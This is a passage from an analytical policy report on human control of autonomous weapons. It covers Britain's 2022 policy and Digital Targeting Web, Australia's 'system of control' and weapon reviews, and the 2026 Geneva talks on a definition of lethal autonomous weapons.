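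The command would not change the directive by itself. Combatant commanders may not use an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions without the specific senior approval, and this would apply to the new commander too. But it would give one powerful officer a mission to get uncrewed systems into service quickly, while the officials who can refuse approval have many other duties. The army is already under orders, issued by its acting secretary on 1 October, to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles) by fiscal year 2028.

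## United Kingdom: "context-appropriate human involvement" and the Digital Targeting Web

Britain's rule on autonomous weapons is far shorter than Directive 3000.09. An annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on military artificial intelligence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the ministry added internal rules for assessing AI. In 2026 it announced large sums for armed drones, robotic vehicles and a network that proposes targets, and a minister argued that the existing policy allows the armed forces to take the human out of the loop.

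### What the 2022 policy requires

Most of the policy concerns military AI in general. It has five principles: consider the effects on people, keep humans responsible, make sure the relevant people understand the system, reduce bias and harm, and make the system reliable. The annex applies the principles to weapons. It allows human involvement through real-time supervision or through limits that people set in advance on the weapon's operation.

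So the annex has no general rule that a person must approve each target. For the hypothetical vehicle on the village road, either supervised fire or advance approval could satisfy the policy if the ministry thought it suited the context. The annex does not specify which contexts suit which arrangement.

There are good reasons to let the required level of human involvement vary with context. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, has a radar seeker that can search a set area for armoured vehicles after launch, without anyone choosing a particular one. That makes some sense against a column of tanks in open country. For Afghanistan, where insurgents moved among civilians, the Royal Air Force acquired a version that an operator could also guide to a chosen target with a laser. A single rule strict enough for Afghanistan would have been too strict for tanks in open country.

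"Involvement" rules out as little as the unqualified "human control" that the campaign group Article 36 criticised in 2013. Any limit therefore depends on "context-appropriate", and the ministry decides what that means, usually in documents it does not publish.

Even official descriptions of the policy vary. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST, 2026) describes the UK as having a "meaningful human control" policy. That phrase implies a minimum level of control in every context, whereas "context-appropriate" involvement could be very slight in an easy one, such as a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea.

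### Who assesses a system and who accepts the risk

In November 2024, the ministry turned the principles into working rules in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The publication covers AI in office software as well as in weapons, and applies from the first plans to the end of a system's use. Project teams must assess ethical risks and keep the assessment up to date. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its AI follows the five principles. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it, and the most serious cases can go to ministers.

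This resembles the American senior review but has a different trigger. Senior US officials review a weapon because it can select and engage targets by itself, whether or not it uses AI, while the level of approval in Britain depends on how the project's assessors rate the risk. A British system that only recommends targets could therefore need a senior official's approval if its assessors rate the risk high enough. In the US, the same system would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. The drawback of the British approach is that the people who rate the risk may also want the project to go ahead.

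A weapon also needs a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. That review and the JSP 936 assessment both cover the system and its intended uses. The commander must still decide where to send the weapon, what to let it attack and for how long, within the rules of engagement for the operation. Britain usually keeps those rules secret.

Britain's policy deals best with the last of the five tests of human control, a responsible person. It also addresses knowledge of the weapon, through the principle of understanding. The annex sets no maximum area or duration for an approval, no minimum time for a decision, and no requirement that somebody be able to recall the weapon. The law of war partly fills this gap because the duty of precaution still binds British commanders, but it sets no numerical limits on time or area either.

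### Does Britain have autonomous weapons?

*MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes the government's usual position that the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has no intention of developing them". Whether this is true depends on how "fully autonomous weapons" are defined.

British military doctrine long reserved the word "autonomous" for very advanced machines. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose among several courses of action to achieve a desired state. A machine that follows programmed rules with a predictable result is only "automated". In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised this definition as clearly different from those used by other governments, and recommended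 aligning it with theirs.

The functional definition in US policy does not require a weapon to understand anything. The 2022 annex comes close to that definition when it refers to weapons that "identify, select and attack targets".

The Royal Navy mounts Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on ships to shoot down missiles at short range. In an earlier briefing, POST lists it among automatic air defence systems that can identify and respond to incoming threats faster than a person could. In its automatic mode, Phalanx detects an object, determines whether it is a threat, and fires if it is. It is therefore an autonomous weapon under the functional definition, and an operator-supervised one under US policy. Under the older British definition it is only automated, because it cannot understand its captain's intent. Whether Britain has had autonomous weapons for decades or has never had any therefore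 depends on the definition used.

The definition matters more for newer weapons than for Phalanx, which nobody seriously proposes to scrap. Like Phalanx, the vehicle that attacks any armoured vehicle on the road until noon doesn't understand intent. It compares images with a list and shoots. Under the older definition, Britain could build it, send it out without a communications link, and still truthfully deny having an autonomous weapon. The word "fully" lets the government go further and exclude any weapon whose mission a person has planned.

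A second House of Lords committee returned to the problem in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) and asked the government to adopt a working definition. The government declined. It has argued that a definition could tie the debate to particular technologies and soon be out of date. That worry is reasonable for a treaty, which is hard to amend, but much less so for national policy, which the ministry can rewrite at any time. Without a definition, the annex can still require human involvement, but outsiders cannot check the denial.

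### Al Carns and the human in the loop

In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the *Financial Times* that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not observe the same limits. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the interview, he had exceptional cases in mind. He added that some British missile systems can already find and strike targets with limited human intervention. He also said that his position did not contradict government policy and that the UK would keep to strict rules on autonomous weapons.

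Some coverage described this as the end of an existing safeguard. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering "lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets", and quoted one as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". But the 2022 annex does not require people always to choose each target. Operators may well do so in practice, and particular rules of engagement may require it. Carns's claim is a correct reading of the published policy if "removing the human" means removing the person who approves each attack. Someone would still have to choose the type of target, the area and the time.

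If he meant that nobody need do even that, the claim would be wrong. But it's hard to imagine a military use for such a weapon, since forces want their weapons to attack the enemy and not whatever they come across. This makes the policy a weak limit, because the only weapon it clearly rules out is one that hardly anybody would want. Whether it permits any other weapon depends on the ministry's view of the context.

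An adversary's speed can justify automatic defence against missiles, where waiting for a person to respond could mean losing a ship. It does not mean that a vehicle guarding a road must be able to attack without approval, and British commanders keep the same legal duties even if an opponent ignores them. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the *Financial Times* that taking people out of targeting decisions could put considerable pressure on the legal framework for military operations.

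### The Defence Investment Plan

The government published its spending plans, *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), a month later, on 30 June. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on an aviation blog, claims the plan says that some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike, but does not quote the passage. The plan's chapters on autonomy, AI, ships, land forces and aircraft contain no such statement.

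They list many machines that could work that way. The government allotted more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. This includes £220 million for Project NYX, which is to provide up to 24 "armed autonomous drones" by 2030 to fly alongside Apache attack helicopters. Another £150 million is for uncrewed ground vehicles. The heavy ones will carry various payloads, and the medium ones will directly support troops in close combat.

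At sea, at least £1.3 billion goes to a "hybrid" fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels. It is to include uncrewed missile platforms (Type 91) and extra-large uncrewed submarines (Type 93), with payloads from the AUKUS programme. The navy aims to have prototypes of both in service by 2030. From the early 2030s, a crewed Common Combat Vessel is supposed to connect and control the missile platforms and the uncrewed radar vessels that accompany them. The people in control may therefore be on another ship, connected by a data link. The plan does not describe what a missile platform would do if the link failed.

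The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to whether a person must approve each attack. The government uses it for minehunters, surveillance craft and future fighter jets as well as for armed drones, often where "uncrewed" would do. An "autonomous" armed drone may fly itself but leave every decision to fire to a person in the Apache, or it may choose its own targets. Because the plan's wording covers both, it neither authorises nor rules out attacks without individual approval.

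The plan also says the ministry will produce a new strategic approach to AI and "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and its responsible use, and that a new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon will work out how to regulate autonomous systems. The plan gives no publication dates for any of these. Taskforce RAID, a new unit for delivering AI quickly, has £100 million over four years, reports directly to the head of the armed forces, and has "permissions and operating freedoms" to move fast. One of its four tasks is to develop swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems in sprints of six to nine months, so the first swarms could be ready before the new rules are.

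Soon afterwards, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting became defence secretary. The new ministers have extended the policy of investing in military AI and so far seem to have left the 2022 wording in place. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Burnham signed an agreement in August that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. A partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy followed in September.

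Real battlefield data should improve target recognition, at least in conditions like Ukraine's. But commanders could become overconfident in the software elsewhere, because a system trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may perform much worse in a Baltic forest or a Pacific port. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces introduce AI, which would help find such weaknesses before a weapon reaches troops.

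### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Much of the AI in these plans will be in headquarters software rather than in weapons. The Digital Targeting Web is a set of connected systems that should let any of the armed forces' sensors pass a target to any suitable weapon. Its designers divide it into "sensors", which detect things, "deciders", which work out what they are and how to respond, and "effectors", which act and can be missiles, tanks, armed drones or cyberattacks. The government promised a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. According to POST, the Digital Backbone, the network it runs on, has been running behind schedule.

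General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the 2025 Strategic Defence Review that recommended the Digital Targeting Web, described it to a parliamentary committee. In his account, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), the web gathers data from satellites, drones, ships, vehicles and mobile phones into a secure cloud. AI manages the data under human supervision and helps with decisions, including "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". Barrons said he would have preferred the name "digital kill web".

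POST gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a navy ship detects drones flying towards a British base on an island. In the other, a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The six steps of an attack in each example are as follows.

| Step | Drones near the island | Suspected tank |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A ship's sensor | A ground radar |
| Identify | The system sends on a preliminary identification, and people at a headquarters confirm it | The system tells a commander of a nearby drone, which confirms the tank's position |
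| Select | People at the headquarters choose a nearby jet | The system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby |
| Approve | The same people order the attack | Not described |
| Fire | The jet | A tank, an armed drone or artillery |
| Assess | Not described | Not described |

In the island example, the ship shoots down some of the drones before the headquarters hears of them, and POST does not say who or what approved this. The ship may have used a gun like Phalanx in its automatic mode, which few people would object to over open water.

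In the tank example, the system recommends a weapon before anyone has approved anything. POST describes the web as a decision support system for human operators, so a commander would presumably still have to agree. That agreement would be a more meaningful check if the commander could watch the drone's video. If the commander saw only a symbol, a confidence score and a recommended gun, it would be close to prompted approval. Confirming an object's position also does not confirm what it is.

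The Army's part of the web is Project ASGARD, which links armoured vehicles, drones, artillery and missiles to software that helps find targets and decide how to strike them. A prototype went to Estonia for a NATO exercise in May 2025, and British troops stationed there now use the approach. The government has spent over £100 million on ASGARD and allotted another £370 million for the next four years. According to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, hundreds of soldiers used the targeting web as part of ASGARD in another exercise, Arrcade Strike, in May 2026.

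In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop the decision software, as Computer Weekly and Drone Wars UK reported. They include Anduril, the German company Helsing, and older arms firms such as QinetiQ and Leonardo. The tender covered only the middle part of an attack, between sensing and striking, and divided it into five lots:

- data integration, which includes checking data and recording where they came from;
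- "accelerators", such as pre-trained models and automated workflows;
- platforms for running the software securely;
- storage and computing at the "edge", on or near the vehicles themselves;
- training and technical advice.

The first lot may matter most for human control. Cole and Wilkinson describe allegations that a US strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it did not catch the mistake. With a record of each item's source and age, a commander could notice that a photograph is old, but only if the screen shows the record and there is time to read it.

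The edge lot covers local computing for places with limited or intermittent connections, which is essential, according to the tender, for "autonomous operations at the edge". A drone that can analyse its own video doesn't need to send it to a headquarters. This saves time and makes jamming less of a problem, but it also means that a person may never see the video. An armed vehicle that recognises an object won't necessarily attack it, but once it can find targets without a communications link, a change of settings might be enough to make it fire on them instead of reporting them.

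### How speed changes an approval

The UK government relies heavily on speed to justify the web. When it announced the project in 2025, it promised that the armed forces would pinpoint and eliminate enemy targets "faster than ever before". The Army wants to become ten times more lethal. Ukraine's DELTA system gives an idea of the scale such networks can reach. The Ukrainian government claimed that DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

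Faster targeting need not harm anyone but the enemy. If software shortens the time between sighting a rocket launcher and striking it, the launcher has less chance to fire or drive into a town. The time saved on passing messages between headquarters could also be used to check the target.

Suppose a headquarters has one officer to approve strikes on an eight-hour shift. The officer can spend 48 minutes on each proposal if there are ten a day, but less than five minutes if there are a hundred, even without breaks. If the software is wrong about one target in a hundred and the officer catches none of the errors, ten proposals a day would lead to roughly one mistaken strike every ten days, and a hundred would lead to roughly one every day. The software's error rate is the same in both cases, and a human approves every strike. More officers would help, but they would also reduce the savings that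 make the system attractive. Experiments on operators' trust in machine advice can test whether people catch such errors.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, obtained slides with the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". The phrase is a slogan rather than a policy, and it could describe something as harmless as routing data between computers. Applied to targeting, it would reverse the usual order by having software deal with ordinary cases and send only the exceptions to a person. The software would then also have to recognise which cases were exceptional. It might do that well when its confidence in an identification is low, but it would do it badly when it makes a wrong identification with high confidence, which is when a person is needed most.

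Even that arrangement might satisfy the annex if someone had set the limits in advance and the ministry judged them appropriate for the context. The outside experts on the ministry's AI ethics panel, who advised on the 2022 principles, had no power to stop it, because the panel was advisory from the start and had no vote on individual projects. The Defence Investment Plan mentions a new AI Expert Advisory Group, but describes it only as a source of external expertise.

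### The objections and the case for flexibility

Drone Wars UK calls the British policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and argues that nobody can know how it will work in practice. Its director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting significantly erodes human oversight and will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties.

The charge of vagueness is mostly fair. The policy gives the ministry a useful question to ask about each weapon, but it gives the public almost no way to judge the answers. Cole's prediction about casualties is less certain. It would come true if the number of strikes rose faster than their accuracy, but it might not if better sensors prevented enough mistakes. Neither Drone Wars UK nor the government has published the figures needed to settle this for ASGARD.

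Jamming is the best argument for flexibility. According to Semafor, drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. If a force requires human approval for every shot, jamming could make its vehicles useless just when it needs them. Against this, Cole and Wilkinson cite a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first such case documented in that war. Russia's conduct is a poor guide to how British forces would use a similar weapon, but they too would be unable to stop a drone that had lost contact with its operators if civilians appeared.

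The ministry could keep the flexibility and publish more of the limits. It could state that a weapon out of contact may attack only in areas its users have good reason to think are empty of civilians, or only for a set number of minutes after somebody last checked. It could set different limits for guns that shoot at missiles and vehicles that shoot at people. Commanders would have less discretion, and an enemy might learn something from the published numbers. The ministry could keep the exact figures secret and still publish the categories and the reasons for them.

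Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, also objects to the ministry's failure to record civilian harm after strikes (Overton, 2026, *Autonomous military targeting*). *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) also criticises secrecy and reliance on private contractors. The objection about records is the most practical. If ASGARD proposes a target and the strike kills a family, someone has to discover the deaths and link them to that proposal before engineers can correct the software or a commander can trust it less. Otherwise the system's history, and perhaps its training data, may record the strike as a success.

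## Australia: control spread across the whole life of a weapon

In March 2019, Australia gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva a working paper on what it called its "system of control". Under this system, people control a weapon through many decisions, the first of them made years before anyone fires it, and approving each attack is only one possible control. Digital Watch's report on the session, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), quotes Australia's claim that the system "incrementally builds upon itself, embedding controls into military processes and capability". Australia had already submitted a paper on its weapon reviews in 2018. According to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), Australia tried to show in both papers that existing humanitarian law is enough to regulate current and foreseeable weapons.

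### From the decision to buy to the review after use

The system has nine stages, from government strategy to evaluation after use. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses a rifle to explain the principle. The government decides to buy the rifle, testers confirm that it performs as expected, and lawyers confirm that its expected use is legal. Soldiers learn how to fire it and what its limits are, and their superiors control when and how they may fire it. A soldier who shoots without asking anyone is therefore still acting within limits set by many other people.

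The main stages would apply to the hypothetical armed vehicle on the village road as follows.

| Stage | What people decide about the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Government strategy | Whether the army should have armed uncrewed vehicles, and broadly what for |
| Design | What the operator's screen shows, and whether the vehicle holds its fire when it loses its link |
| Testing | How often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what terrain and weather |
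| Weapon review | Whether the army can use it lawfully, and under what restrictions |
| Training | What operators and commanders must know about its errors before they may use it |
| Rules of engagement | In which situations it may fire, and on whose authority |
| Targeting procedure | Whether to send it to this road this morning, against which targets and until when |
| Review after use | What it hit, and what should change at the earlier stages |

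Nobody at any of these stages knows before the attack that a bus will break down at ten o'clock beside an approaching armoured vehicle, but they can prepare for something like it. The designers could program the weapon not to fire when a vehicle other than the target is within the blast radius, and the testers could check that this works. The lawyers could restrict the weapon to roads that are closed to civilian traffic. The commander could insist on live video. Any one of these measures might save the passengers, although the designers' rule might also let a tank escape by driving close to a bus.

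### The case for early controls, and the gaps between them

Sanders concludes from the system that, with the right design and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without any human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Many campaigners would reject this conclusion. Proportionality, which depends on the military situation, the time and the place, is the hardest legal requirement to meet. Sanders argues that people could set a control in advance that stops the weapon from attacking where nobody can assess those factors properly.

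There are good reasons to control a weapon throughout its life, not only when it fires. A test team can measure how often the software confuses tractors with tanks, which an operator watching a screen can't do. A limit built into the vehicle also keeps working when an enemy jams its radio, which would disable an operator's cancel button.

The main weakness is that people at each stage can assume someone else has dealt with a problem. Suppose the lawyers approve the vehicle because they expect commanders to keep it away from villages. The commander sends it to the village road, thinking it must be able to cope with civilians because it passed its review. The operator assumes the commander has checked the road. All of them have done their jobs more or less properly, but nobody has decided what should happen to the bus. Sanders calls this risk a diffusion of accountability and recommends assigning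 responsibilities clearly across the whole system, while noting that critics could say the same of most modern military processes.

Sanders also points out that the system mostly describes how modern armed forces already buy and use weapons. This makes it easy to adopt, but a military could also claim to comply without changing anything. Australia would still have to decide which rules of war depend so much on context that a machine cannot apply them, and how well a machine must perform at the rest, because the list of stages doesn't specify either.

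Michael Ryan, a retired Australian major general, is more optimistic. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, published in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, he argued that armies have 5,000 years of experience in overseeing subordinates and confirming who is accountable, and now need to adapt it to machines. Some of it should carry over easily, such as recording who gave which order. But armies also rely on subordinates' fear of punishment or shame at a mistake, which has no obvious equivalent in software.

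### The AI policy of March 2026

For several years Australia had a theory of control but no published defence policy on AI. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) filled part of that gap in March. The policy covers AI from research to decommissioning, in offices as well as in weapons. It requires lawful use, adherence to five principles (accountability, mitigation of bias and harm, explainability, attention to the effects on people, and reliability and security), and controls in proportion to the risk.

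Its most useful contribution is the Accountable Officer. At every point in a system's life, one identifiable official must be accountable for it. When the system moves to a new stage, for example from purchase to service, the department must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must first document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. Officers may delegate authority but remain accountable, and everyone else remains accountable for their own decisions.

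This addresses the gap between the lawyers and the commander. If the review limits the vehicle to roads without civilian traffic, the handover documents should record that restriction, and an investigator could later establish who knew of it. The record is less useful if the restriction never reaches the officer who sends the vehicle out. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who usually work far from where the vehicle operates. The commander is also accountable, but the policy does not specify which of these people must decide what the vehicle does when it encounters a bus.

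The policy also requires an appropriate "control model", which describes how people and the machine interact and how people keep control while it operates. The examples range from a person in the loop to machines teaming with other machines. The Accountable Officer chooses the model according to the technology's purpose and limits, and must ensure that users have enough training for the risk. The policy neither reserves any model for weapons nor rules any out for them. A capability manager could therefore choose direct fire or advance approval for the vehicle, if the choice was lawful and the manager could justify the risk.

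Officials are sometimes more definite about a particular machine. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told the same inquiry as Ryan that the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft designed to work with crewed ones, is "semi-autonomous" and that "we always have a person in control of it". He may have meant control of the flight and not of the choice of targets, but his statement at least rules out operating the aircraft without any human control.

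The policy applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A simple munition that dives on any radar signal selects its own target but may not meet that definition. It would still need a weapon review.

### How Australia reviews a weapon

According to Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a report on an earlier inquiry, the department told members that it reviews new and "materially modified" weapons both before acquiring them and before using them. It will not deploy a weapon that it cannot use lawfully. The 2026 policy also requires staff who study, develop or buy AI for a weapon to seek legal advice as early as possible on whether, and at what stages, a review is necessary.

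For a rifle, the reviewers can use simple figures, such as how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance. Sanders lists harder questions for an autonomous weapon. Does the software identify the objects it is allowed to attack well enough? Can the weapon tell when to abort if something else enters the area its munition would damage? The broken-down bus is an example of the second question. Test data alone can't answer that question, because someone first has to decide how often the weapon may be wrong.

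It is also unclear which parts of a system the lawyers should review. McLaughlin (2021) raised this question in a Canberra talk, *Some Legal Aspects of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The vehicle's gun may have passed a review years ago on a crewed tank, and its cameras and radio are not weapons. But the software that connects them determines what the gun hits, so a review of the gun alone would miss the most important part.

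At sea, even a review of the whole system might not be enough to show that an attack would be lawful. Under the law of the sea, a warship needs a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. McLaughlin notes that an uncrewed vessel might count only as an auxiliary, which may defend itself but has no right to attack. An uncrewed submarine hunter could then carry a lawful torpedo and still have no right to fire it at an enemy submarine that was not attacking it.

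The Australian Defence Force has since revised its guide to weapon reviews. RAND Australia, a research organisation, told the later inquiry that the new guide has a three-part framework, which supplements the traditional process with a "functional review" for technologies such as AI and autonomous systems. This should make the software harder to overlook, but how much harder depends on how much test data the reviewers get and what they are allowed to refuse.

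A supplier may also retrain the vehicle's recognition program many times after the first review. The department's practice already requires another review if "materially modified" includes a retrained program. If the term covers only physical changes, the vehicle could recognise quite different things as tanks a year later without a lawyer reviewing it again. A clear rule on whether retraining counts would probably improve human control more than another general principle would.

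The Australian Human Rights Commission told the first inquiry that the reviews lack transparency and accountability. Countries do not have to disclose the results, and no mechanism compels them to carry out a review. The commission also considers it arguably impossible for AI to comply with the rule on proportionality, since AI cannot understand the value of a human life. The commission wants an informed human in the loop, who actively examines what the machine produces and knows that people tend to trust it too much.

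Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, disagreed that the law was inadequate. He argued that existing rules can in principle cover new technology, although some may need fresh interpretation. If nobody had the intent or knowledge required for a criminal conviction, the country that chose to use the weapon would still be responsible. The committee agreed with Liivoja. But a country's responsibility is a poor substitute for a person's, because Australia could pay compensation for the bus and perhaps nobody would have understood the weapon well enough to take the blame.

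Members of parliament seem to know little about how the reviews work in practice. In the later report, the committee states that the inquiry received "limited evidence" on how the department ensures compliance, but that it is satisfied the armed forces comply. It also recommends that the government make sure its regulation of autonomous systems is fit for purpose, though the committee probably had too little evidence to judge whether it already was.

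### Ninety seconds to approve an ally's target

A 2026 article on The Cove describes the problem from the commander's side, starting in a coalition headquarters at 2:47 a.m. An ally's AI model recommends that an Australian commander strike one of seven targets, with a reported confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, but the commander has never met any of them. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the Australian legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, puts a question to the ally's staff, and approves the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander had to invent the procedure on the spot.

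The article argues that Australia has not published the standard it would hold this commander to. The 2026 policy has principles but no procedure for such a case, and the two main doctrine publications on targeting and the law of armed conflict do not provide one. The US, the UK and NATO each have their own wording, with different implications for procedures, training and records, and Australia "has not chosen between them in published doctrine". The article claims that, in practice, Australians who serve with allies work to whatever standard the ally has built into its software.

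As the article acknowledges, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply whoever made the software, and so does the test of what a reasonable commander would do. The gap is in what that commander should check when they have 90 seconds and the evidence belongs to someone else. After a mistaken strike, both an investigator and the commander's defence lawyer would need an answer to that.

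The article treats this as a question of "command responsibility", which is slightly misleading because in law the term mainly covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. The commander in this example approves the strike personally and is directly responsible for that decision. The doctrine fits better with a more senior officer who assigned people to approve strikes without a workable procedure, though it would still apply only if someone committed a crime.

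The article does not ask Australia to adopt "meaningful human control" as a separate standard, and Australia did not join the 42 states that endorsed the phrase in 2025. Instead it calls for a published table of procedures, arranged by phase of targeting, tempo and the role of the AI. With its five phases, three tempos and three roles, that would make 45 combinations. It also wants a rule on when an updated model needs another legal review, and training for officers in how to use authority over targets that an AI has proposed. Until those exist, it suggests five procedures that units could try out:

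- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Staff flag recommendations from models with doubtful or unknown training data, from an ally, or from a recently updated model.
- A second person with authority must agree to strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike.
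- After each strike that an AI recommended, the unit records the model, its confidence score and the checks that people made.

Some of these would be hard to do in the time allowed. Five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each question and its answer, and finding independent evidence could take hours. The questions would work best if staff had prepared the answers beforehand, or if an unanswered question meant no strike, but the article proposes neither condition. A flag for doubtful data changes the paperwork and the later review but "does not stop the strike", so it should help the next commander more than the present one. The second approval could stop a strike, but only if the second person has information that the first one lacks. The article ends by reminding commanders that they are allowed to say no.

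### A doctrine that names the points of intervention

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, goes further in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Mako wants the Australian Defence Force to write an explicit doctrine on meaningful human control that defines when a person has to intervene. *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*, a 2016 article from the army's journal hosted by the Australian Army Research Centre, had already discussed whether national policy should expressly require such control.

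Mako does not list the points. For the vehicle on the road, such a doctrine might require a person to confirm each target wherever civilians could be present, and to renew the vehicle's permission to fire every half-hour. If the vehicle lost its link, the permission would expire. The commander would then know which decisions not to delegate to the vehicle, and the designers would know which requests it must be able to send.

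An independent body within the armed forces would check high-risk systems against the doctrine before they enter service. Testers would play the enemy and try to make the systems fail by introducing poor communications, deliberate interference and contacts that are hard to identify. Mako proposes these tests because assumptions about human oversight may not hold under such pressure. Independence would also help stop officials from assessing their own projects, but because the body would be inside the armed forces, it would still answer to people who want the weapons.

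Required points of intervention are harder to apply under water, because an operator cannot confirm an attack by an armed UUV that cannot communicate. The doctrine would either have to forbid the attack or accept a decision made before launch, with strict limits on area, time and type of target. Mako does not rule out the second option, which is close to the 2019 system of control except that it would state which early decision counts as the approval. The article separately proposes that the AUKUS partners agree on when autonomous systems may operate without direct human oversight.

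The three countries could find it difficult to agree, because they certify software for autonomous systems differently and AI components may change faster than anyone can validate them. An Australian doctrine would also have limited effect on an ally's targeting software, unless Australian commanders had the right to refuse the software's recommendations and the information they needed to do so.

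Department officials have defended their approach in general terms, but it is unclear whether the department has answered either article directly. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas introduces a 2026 podcast in which Paul Robards, the department's chief data integration officer, and a colleague explain how AI can support human judgment while commanders remain accountable for the outcome. The commander at 2:47 a.m. would already have known this, and according to The Cove, the department is still reviewing the doctrine that could tell the commander what to check.

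## Geneva: what the three governments accept and refuse

Australia, Britain and the United States also discuss autonomous weapons with other countries in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols set the rules for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each country decides which protocols to accept. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but there is no protocol on them yet (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

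In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft called the rolling text and revised it as governments commented. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

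Both the group and the convention's conferences decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a text. They therefore adopt only what the most reluctant governments can tolerate. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners blame years of stalemate on states "weaponizing" this rule. South Korea and South Africa defended the CCW at a meeting in September, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They want to keep the major military powers in the talks and think that splitting the work between several forums would weaken it.

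### Which weapons the text covers

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The governments argued over almost every word of this definition in the final week, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition. Britain wanted to keep "can" so that the text would cover whatever a weapon is able to do. Israel and Greece preferred "to identify, select and engage", which would tie the definition more closely to what the weapon's designers intended.

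The final wording of the definition is "is capable of". Before the group adopted it, the chair stated for the record that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A manufacturer therefore could not exclude an armed vehicle from the definition by calling it a scout.

The text does not count a weapon as autonomous if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. The chair explained that the people must have identified the group themselves. If they only name a class of targets and the weapon finds the individual targets, the weapon counts as autonomous.

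Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons in almost the same way as the Geneva text, so the United States conceded little. Britain conceded more, at least on paper, because the Geneva description seems to cover weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which older British doctrine would have called automated rather than autonomous. But the chair called the text a "working characterization", and Britain can still use its own terms at home.

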